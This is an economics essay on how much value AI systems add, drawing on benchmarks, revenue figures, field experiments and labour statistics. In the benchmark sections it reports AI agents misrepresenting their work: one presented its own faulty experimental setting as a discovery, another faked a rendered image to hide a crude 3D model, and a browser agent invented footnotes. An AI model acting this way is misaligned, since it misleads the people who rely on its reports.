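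All these figures describe the next decade or so. If AI reached saturation, meaning it was profitable for every exposed task, and saved 80% of the labour, as in the contract review that a lawyer spends an hour checking, the gain would be 0.40 × 0.57 × 0.80, or about 18% of output. If AI were also free and needed no checking, the gain would be 23%. Either gain would permanently raise the level of output, but growth would then return to roughly its old rate.

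The formula is least reliable for changes this large. It follows from Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. Tasks that AI can't do may also hold back the rest of production, a problem that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call weak links.

### Desk work and physical work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and average pay for 22 broad groups of occupations. Multiplying the two for May 2023 gives a total wage bill of about $9.9 trillion a year. Wages have risen since, but each group's share of the total changes slowly. The last column of the table applies Arnon's exposure rates to each group's wages.

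| Kind of work | Yearly wages | Share of all wages | Exposed share of these wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly desk work: management, business and finance, computing, engineering, science, law, arts and media, office support | $4.5 trillion | 46% | 59% |
| Mixed: sales, teaching, social services, doctors, nurses and other health professionals | $2.4 trillion | 24% | 36% |
| Mainly physical or personal service: care, security, food, cleaning, farming, construction, repair, production, transport | $3.0 trillion | 30% | 15% |

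Across all groups, exposed wages come to 40% of the total, the same as Arnon's figure for the whole economy. They amount to about $4 trillion a year, two thirds of it in desk work. The divisions between the rows are rough. The sales group, for instance, includes both shop cashiers and people who sell software by video call, and managers spend many of their hours in meetings.

A job can have a low exposure rate without needing superhuman ability. Cleaning and grounds maintenance has the lowest rate in Arnon's estimates, 2.6%, because the work is physical. Much of the unexposed 60% of wages therefore pays for work that ordinary people do well, and a human-level system with capable robots could in principle do a good part of it.

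Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) point out in *How exposed is work to robotics* that language-model studies leave out most physical tasks by design, and they built a separate index for robots. From 78 technical sources they compiled 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. A language model then scored how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations. Each occupation's exposure score depends on these ratings and on how much the occupation relies on each ability. Pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and lorry drivers scored near the top, and university teachers of foreign languages scored lowest. Exposure to robots is higher in jobs that pay less and require less education, the reverse of the pattern for language models.

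The robot scores are relative, so nobody can convert them into a share of the $3 trillion wage bill. Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound because it does not account for what current robots can do, what they cost or whether regulators would allow them. The second row of the table is even harder to classify. A language model could do a nurse's paperwork and a robot may one day be able to lift a patient, but patients may want a person to do the rest of the job.

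### Work that is not on the list

O\*NET describes what people already do, and raters judge whether AI could do it faster at the same quality. Drafting a contract would therefore get the same rating whether the AI only halved the time or also prevented disputes that no legal team would have foreseen. Similarly, a rating for research can include the hours AI saves a chemist, but not the value of a compound no chemist would have found.

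By these ratings, the 23% is therefore a rough limit on what language models could save on today's exposed tasks. It isn't a limit on the value of AI, even human-level AI, because it also leaves out work that clients would buy only at a lower price. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it excludes the automation of research. Arnon likewise excludes new products and effects on innovation.

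Jones and Tonetti offer a way to think about the missing work. They keep a fixed list of very general tasks, such as tilling the soil, and treat inventions as new procedures for doing them. Farmers have tilled by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor. On this view, a superhuman invention might add no tasks to the list and still transform the productivity of a centuries-old one. A rater living when farmers ploughed with oxen could have marked tilling as suitable for a machine, but could not have calculated what the tractor would be worth.

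The ratings also go out of date as models improve. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output on text-based tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of output good enough to use without edits rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that a computer can update it when new evidence appears, which should at least let readers see how the ratings have aged.

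The newer ratings, however, are harder to connect with imitative AI. The 2023 raters had in mind models trained mostly to predict text, with some reinforcement learning on human preferences. The 2026 raters had to imagine an agent that plans and operates software, and developers now train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. Some of the extra direct exposure in the new index may therefore depend on that training, even though people already do every task in the index.

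## Tests of AI on paid professional work

Exposure ratings are judgements about what AI could do. Several organisations have tested this more directly by giving AI systems assignments from real occupations and comparing the results with professionals' work. In 2026, leading models won most comparisons on self-contained office tasks but completed fewer than one in six freelance projects to a professional standard.

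### Office tasks: GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to turn a client's request and a price spreadsheet into a quotation.

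Experts then compare the model's file with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, winning 60% and tying 14%. Models have improved since, so the test probably has little room left to distinguish the best ones.

A firm couldn't hand 74% of this work to AI without checking the output, because the professional's file was better in the other 26% of cases and nobody knows in advance which cases those are. The score also gives a clumsy layout the same weight as a wrong price.

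Some narrower tests show a larger lead for AI. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test for which the data company Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified, well-defined accounting tasks. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The sample is small and Mercor sells data to AI developers, but the gap is very large. The result isn't superhuman, because someone had to know the right answers to grade the work, but it does show that an ordinary professional's first attempt can be a low standard.

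### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole projects that people had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. One project is to use photographs of a set of earbuds to make a 3D model and five animations of the earbuds' features. Another is to rearrange a song for a given list of instruments. The 240 projects are worth about $144,000 in total. They took the professionals 29 hours each on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours.

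The researchers left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also needed to inspect each result in a web browser, which favoured design, video and other visual work.

Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the human's. Mazeika and colleagues used an overall judgement instead of a checklist because a design can satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Their evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the AI's work failed on nearly every project. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects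 at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Manus, the best agent in the first results, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total. According to Scale AI, the data company that helped build the index, those projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. Manus therefore succeeded mainly on cheaper work.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of this rise came from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two,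 so its lead over them is not purely due to ability.

Those budgets allow a rough estimate of what a 15.8% success rate is worth. Suppose a client spends the full $150 on Fable 5 and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. On a $600 project, which is about the average, the client avoids the freelancer's fee 15.8% of the time. That saves an average of $95, so the client loses $55 on average, plus the cost of checking the result. Even without the checking cost, trying the AI first would break even only on projects that cost about $950 or more. The client would do much better if they could tell in advance which projects suit the model, or if the model used less than its full budget.

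### How long a task can be: METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It records how long skilled people take over each task, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For its first results, in March 2025, METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a few seconds of human work to many hours. Programs can score most of them automatically. METR then fits a curve that amounts to

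chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The best model in those first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. By February 2026 the horizon was 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2, according to *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group expected the horizon to double roughly twice a year. If that pace held, the leading models would reach about 20 hours by December 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

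A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, which would be a poor success rate for an employee. In METR's first results, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon. If success rates fall with task length along the same curve, a model with a 6.6-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 80 minutes, and 95% of the time on tasks of about 13 minutes.

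The measure also works badly outside software. In the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety found that models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. For tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. That would cut a 6.6-hour horizon to between four and ten minutes.

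Later results suggest that both limits have moved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of multistep computer use. In MirrorCode, a test developed by Epoch and METR, models work alone for up to several weeks to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So length alone is becoming less of an obstacle in programming, where a model can run its code to see whether it works.

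### An employer's standard: Epoch AI's own work

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. The score was the share of Epoch's criteria for human work that the result met, and 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

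*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November study, tested six newer models and found that none met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

On research tasks, the models in the November study reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the same round, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of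 Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

A model can score 82% and still produce little finished work. Suppose a report has to meet 20 criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 2% of its reports will meet all 20. For half of them to pass, the model would have to meet each criterion 96.6% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in the same reports, so more than 2% would pass, but the last few percentage points still matter far more to an employer than the average score suggests.

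Epoch's result may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once models can do it will always show models failing. The models also had a single attempt, whereas employees normally revise their work after comments from colleagues. The October test had 11 tasks from one research group, so it is better evidence about work for a demanding employer than about office work in general.

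### Why a good result is not a replacement

Feedback did not rescue an earlier attempt. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, gave AI agents three tasks from Epoch's work, and all three failed:

- Claude Code had to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable inputs. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with around forty comments in total, so many small errors remained that Ho would rather have started again.
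- ChatGPT's browser agent had to copy a finished article into Epoch's newsletter, which is part of a two-hour publishing routine. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

By then, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval. The two findings are compatible because GDPval supplies everything the model needs and grades one finished file. In the medical equipment example, the account manager receives the client's request, the price list and a clear instruction. In an actual job, the manager might have to notice that the request is ambiguous, call the client, and remember that a colleague promised this customer a discount last year.

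Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, in which models have to find the relevant documents among unrelated files and half-finished projects. In February 2026, the best score was 30% on its tasks, which take an expert about two hours, compared with 74% on GDPval's tasks, which take about seven. The APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, so having to find the documents can't account for the whole difference.

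An AI agent can answer a client's question correctly but leave out something the client needs to know, and a grader who checks only the answer would miss the omission. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from Surge AI, another data company, a client called Anna asks whether to sell her former home in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it failed to mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

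An agent that passed all three of Ho's tests would still not have taken over the job. Ho gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding at the hardest task by late 2028 or early 2029, but expected to keep working for several years after that, because a job changes once AI can do part of it. Epoch's staff used to prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If AI writes better questions, the interviewer's role becomes understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups. Ho thinks such shifts can go on for a surprisingly long time, because people often discover what else a job requires only after automating the obvious part.

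A new employee also improves with practice. Epoch tested whether models do by having them play a complex board game repeatedly, and as of July 2026 it had found little evidence that they learned from experience. A model that still makes its first-week mistakes in its sixth month needs far more supervision than a person who started at the same level.

### Sorting the failures

The table sorts these failures by whether an ordinary competent worker would have avoided them.

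| What went wrong | Example | Would a competent worker avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable details | Made-up footnotes in a copied article | Yes |
| Work below professional quality | A crowded chart; a 3D model of a ring with crude prongs | Yes, with training in design |
| Poor checking of its own work | Reporting a faulty experimental setting as a discovery | Yes, in most cases |
| Too little initiative | Leaving out the deadline for a tax break | Yes, a competent tax adviser would |
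| Unoriginal research plans | Reusing existing ideas | An experienced researcher often would |
| Poor tools or too little time | A one-hour limit on projects that took people days | Probably not, under the same limits |

A person would probably have failed under the one-hour limit too, but human-level ability would have been enough to avoid the other failures. The same seems true of most failures in the Remote Labor Index. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the failures in the original results were due to work below professional standard and another 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files.

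Poor self-checking may be the most costly weakness, because it stops clients from using more AI to catch the errors. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that a separate AI critic improved the results. But the AI judge it built to replace human evaluators accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, but the AI judge, like the agents, is bad at operating professional software. As long as people have to check the work, their wages limit the savings.

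Unoriginal research is the hardest failure to classify. Epoch's employees produce usable research plans, so a model that can't is below human level on that task. But the failure also resembles what Byrnes expects of imitative systems, that they will work well with existing ideas but develop new ones poorly. Imitation alone may not fix the other failures either, because reliability may depend on reinforcement learning.

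### What employers still lack

On one view, most unmet demand is for full human-level competence, and clients would pay far more for an agent they could trust with a whole ordinary job than for one that exceeds every expert. These tests support the idea that demand for human-level work is unmet, though they don't compare it with demand for superhuman systems. People had paid for most of the freelance projects, and in July 2026 the best agent failed on 84% of the projects. Hong and colleagues make a similar argument to explain why AI's economic impact lags behind its test scores. They argue that a person still has to find and fix each mistake in an output that meets 65% of the criteria, and that much of the value arrives only when the work passes without correction.

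The tests can't show how much more value superhuman systems would capture than human-level ones, because nearly every assignment is one that a professional has already completed or could complete. They also cover little of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O\*NET, about 5%.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, and that the strongest models will matter most in a few fields. This is a reason to doubt that tests should focus on the average job. Their test, GDPx, therefore covers areas such as chip design, biology, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. If they are right, demand for the best models depends heavily on work where a slightly better result is worth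 a great deal. But high prices in those fields wouldn't by themselves show demand for superhuman ability, because a chip company might pay the same price to get work its own engineers could do, but months sooner.

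## What deployed systems earn and change

By late 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of about $130 billion a year, although the best agents still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Sales are a useful check on test results because buyers risk their own money and can stop paying. But a price is only a lower limit on what a buyer expects the work to be worth, and it doesn't show whether the work needed superhuman ability.

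### Revenue and losses

OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, so its figures in the table come from press reports summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its stock market listing, as described in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

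| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Growth from a year earlier | Almost threefold | About twelvefold |
| Latest annualised revenue | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |
| Adjusted operating result for the quarter | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of $2.5 billion |

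Annualised revenue extends a recent period to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one strong month raises the figure quickly. This method gives $81 billion, while multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud providers differently. If a cloud provider sells $100 of model use and keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI records $70, which makes Anthropic look larger.

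Most of the rest of the market belongs to big technology companies. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cited an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for all generative AI, or about 0.2% of a $100 trillion world economy. Every other company devoted to developing models was below $1 billion a year in the latest figures You and Bye had. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had 30 million paying users by the middle of 2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier.

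You and Bye calculated, "very naively", that if the industry's revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Growth has since slowed. Over the next three months or so, each company's annualised revenue rose by about 25%, which is equivalent to growing roughly 2.4-fold in a year, and OpenAI's was flat for the last two of those months. The report that Forlini summarises attributes the flat revenue partly to a poor reception for GPT-6.2. That model matched Claude Fable 5.2 on benchmarks but not on Epoch's own work, so buyers may care more about finished work than about benchmark scores, though two months of one company's sales are weak evidence.

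The two companies together lost money. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter. Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes share-based pay and some charitable donations, and with those included it had an operating loss of $567 million. Investors are therefore paying for part of what customers receive, although individual sales may still be profitable because the companies' costs include developing future models.

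Competition passes more of the benefit to customers. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Customers can also leave easily. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from usage fees, much of it without any long-term commitment. Even so, more than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million in the year to September, which suggests they were doing more than experimenting.

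### What people use it for

Programming accounts for much of what businesses buy. You and Bye suggest that revenue accelerated in 2026 because coding agents became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks in a sample of Claude conversations from November 2025, but the ten most common made up 24% of use. Coding dominated. By February 2026 the top ten's share had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

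Businesses delegate to AI more often than individuals do. Anthropic found in September 2025 that when companies connected Claude to their own software, they gave it a task to complete in 77% of uses. In the chat application, the share was about 50%, and people otherwise used Claude to learn, get feedback or improve a draft step by step.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that about 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Writing was the most common work use, at about 40% of work messages, and most of those were requests to edit or translate the user's own text. Only about 4% of all messages concerned programming. For Claude, private use accounts for about 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026),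 a Chinese article on Anthropic's June data.

Competent people already do almost all of these things for one another, so current revenue is mostly evidence of demand for human-level work. But developers train the coding agents that earn much of that revenue partly by reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence about purely imitative systems. The usage data also group conversations by task, not quality, so an exceptional piece of programming counts the same as a routine one.

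### How much of the benefit stays with users

The two companies' combined revenue of about $131 billion equals 3.3% of the $4 trillion that US employers pay for exposed work. US employers' spending on the two companies is a smaller share, because the revenue is worldwide and includes personal subscriptions. If we assume that half of the revenue comes from US employers, they spend about $65 billion, or 1.6% of what they pay for exposed work.

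Surveys of time saved give a rough idea of how much value users get from AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) asked US workers in late 2024 how much longer their work would have taken without AI. The answers implied a saving of 1.4% of all working hours, including those of people who didn't use AI. On a wage bill of $9.9 trillion, that is worth about $140 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were then earning $6.5 billion a year worldwide.

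Since then the companies' revenue has grown twentyfold. Time saved can't have grown as much, because twenty times 1.4% is 28% of all working hours. The sellers' share of the benefit has therefore probably risen. The table shows what would be left for US employers and workers after paying $65 billion.

| Working hours saved | Worth per year | Share left after paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, as in late 2024 | $140 billion | 53% |
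| 3% | $300 billion | 78% |
| 5% | $495 billion | 87% |

Usage has grown a lot since 2024, so something near the middle row seems most likely. All three rows rely on workers' own estimates of the time they save, and assume that the saved time goes into other useful work. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed no effect on pay or hours larger than a percentage point or two. Some of the saved time may have gone into longer breaks or more careful work.

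Private users seem to keep an even larger share of the value. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Collis and Brynjolfsson reported that the Americans they surveyed wanted an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated a total of $97 billion for 82 million users in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion of US revenue for the main providers. People often ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the ratio of 14 to 1 is probably too high.

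### Spreading the habits of the best workers

The clearest case of human-level AI adding value comes from a software company's help desk. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat. An assistant built on an early GPT model read each conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. The agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

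The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations, labeled by whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took and whether the agent was a top performer at the company. The model could learn which phrases and questions the best agents used. The company gave agents access to the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare each agent's change in performance with that of agents who didn't have it yet. This design is weaker than random assignment, but it controls for lasting differences between agents and for changes that affected everyone.

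With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. For example, if a beginner solves 1.5 problems an hour and a veteran solves 2.5, a 30% improvement for the beginner alone would shrink the gap from 1.0 to 0.55 problems an hour, without anyone exceeding the veteran's original rate.

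Two other results suggest that the assistant did more than speed up typing, and that other agents learned the best agents' methods from it. Weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of stronger agents, and when the system broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

The gains stop once everyone works like the best agents, because there is nothing left to copy. The best agents supplied the most valuable examples but gained the least, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay them for those examples. If the best agents start following the assistant's suggestions instead of finding their own solutions, later versions will have less to learn from.

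### Field experiments with smaller gains, and losses

Studies of programmers have produced the most varied results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. The companies gave a random selection of 4,867 developers an assistant that suggests code. Those developers completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for junior staff, though the margin of error runs from about 6% to 46%. Tasks were measured by the number of code changes submitted, which is a poor guide to the quality or size of the changes.

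METR found the opposite with experts. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Errors of that size would make the survey estimates of time saved nearly useless. However, developers who know a project well may be unusually hard to help.

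In a 2026 update, METR estimated that newer tools made returning developers about 18% faster and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither estimate ruled out zero effect. METR thinks the true gain is larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI and withheld from the study the tasks where they expected it to help most. The original slowdown therefore no longer describes current tools, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason for caution about surveys.

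The time AI saves office workers has not always changed what they get done. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested Microsoft's Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 companies. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work they did. A worker can answer email faster alone but needs everyone's agreement to shorten a weekly meeting.

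The help desk's pattern of larger gains for weaker workers also has exceptions. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average it had no effect on their sales and profits. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were already struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups received similar advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a specific question, whereas a business owner has to decide which general advice to follow, and a weaker owner may lack the judgement to do that.

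### National statistics

None of this yet stands out in national productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, while AI revenue multiplied. But the best estimate from the exposure studies was a gain of just under 0.3 percentage points a year, which ordinary movements in the growth rate could easily hide. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, and it leaves out almost all the benefit of private use.

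Young workers' jobs offer a more sensitive measure, because firms can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. The evidence is mixed:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford (2026) found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.
- In France, the Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.
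- In Canada, a 2026 study by Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

The Canadian result matters for interpreting those from France and the United States, because a weak economy usually hurts newcomers first, whatever their exposure to AI. But a weak economy can't easily explain why exposed occupations did worse than others in those two countries. A reversal of the technology hiring boom after the pandemic could explain part of the difference, since many of the most exposed jobs are in software.

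Employers' accounts are consistent with a modest effect on hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but less hiring, based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Beginners gained most from the help desk assistant, which made them more useful, but a firm has less reason to hire a beginner when an agent completes the beginner's tasks alone.

### Slow adoption or limited ability

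A small effect on the economy could mean that firms have been slow to use what AI can already do, or that AI can't yet do enough. Both would leave output and employment almost unchanged, so national statistics can't show which is the cause.

Some of the delay is due to adoption. Copilot's paying users grew by half in a single quarter, and The Decoder reports that people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it. Managers in Anthropic's interviews often found the most valuable uses only after reorganising jobs around AI, which takes time whether or not the models improve. You and Bye similarly expect that revenue would keep growing for a while if the models stopped improving.

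The limits of AI's ability are easier to see at a company that already uses it almost everywhere. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. But human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic is studying itself and sells the product, so the reported gains deserve more caution than the reported bottleneck.

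Faster adoption wouldn't remove that bottleneck, but agents as reliable as a trusted colleague would.

### When an average driver's standard is too low

Some buyers and regulators ask for more than ordinary human performance, and driving is the best-documented case. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities and gives more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November.

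On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls.

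Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake by one is likely to be a mistake that all of them would make in the same place. This is a good reason to treat them differently from human drivers, whom no state would ban from its freeways because a few ignored a road closure. An average over 270 million miles can also hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. The cars were much safer than people overall, but worse at dealing with police roadblocks, which most people know not to drive around.

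The 82% figure doesn't represent strictly superhuman performance either, because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A careful driver who was always sober, rested and attentive might come much closer to Waymo's record. A machine can be considerably safer than the average driver by driving competently every time.

Even so, imitation alone may not be enough to make a system drive more safely than the average person. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a simulated driver on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. It did well in ordinary traffic but less well in dangerous situations, which are rare in the training data. Adding reinforcement learning, with simple penalties for things like collisions, reduced failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%. Demand for safer-than-average driving can therefore give developers a reason to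 go beyond imitation, even if a very careful human driver would meet that standard.

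## Models of production and growth

A taxi firm with free and perfectly safe drivers would still have to buy cars and fuel. Similarly, when AI makes one part of an economy's work very cheap, the gain depends on how far producers can substitute that work for other inputs. The earlier estimate that AI at saturation would add about 18% to output leaves out this substitution. Economists' models of production account for it, and some also explain how human-level machines could speed up growth.

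### What cheaper tasks are worth

Suppose a building firm spends 30% of its budget on desk work, such as drawings, permits and purchasing, and 70% on site work. AI cuts the cost of the desk work to a tenth. If every house needs fixed amounts of both, work that used to cost $100 now costs $70 + $3 = $73, so the firm can build 37% more houses on the same budget (100/73 = 1.37). Even if desk work were free, the site work would still cost $70, so the gain can't exceed 43% (100/70 = 1.43).

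In practice the firm would use more desk work once it became cheap. It might draw every pipe and cable in advance, for example, so that electricians waste less time on site. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily the firm can substitute desk work for site work. If desk work becomes 1% cheaper relative to site work, the firm uses about σ% more of it per hour of site work. At σ = 0.5, if the relative price of desk work falls tenfold, the firm uses about 3.2 times as much of it per hour of site work.

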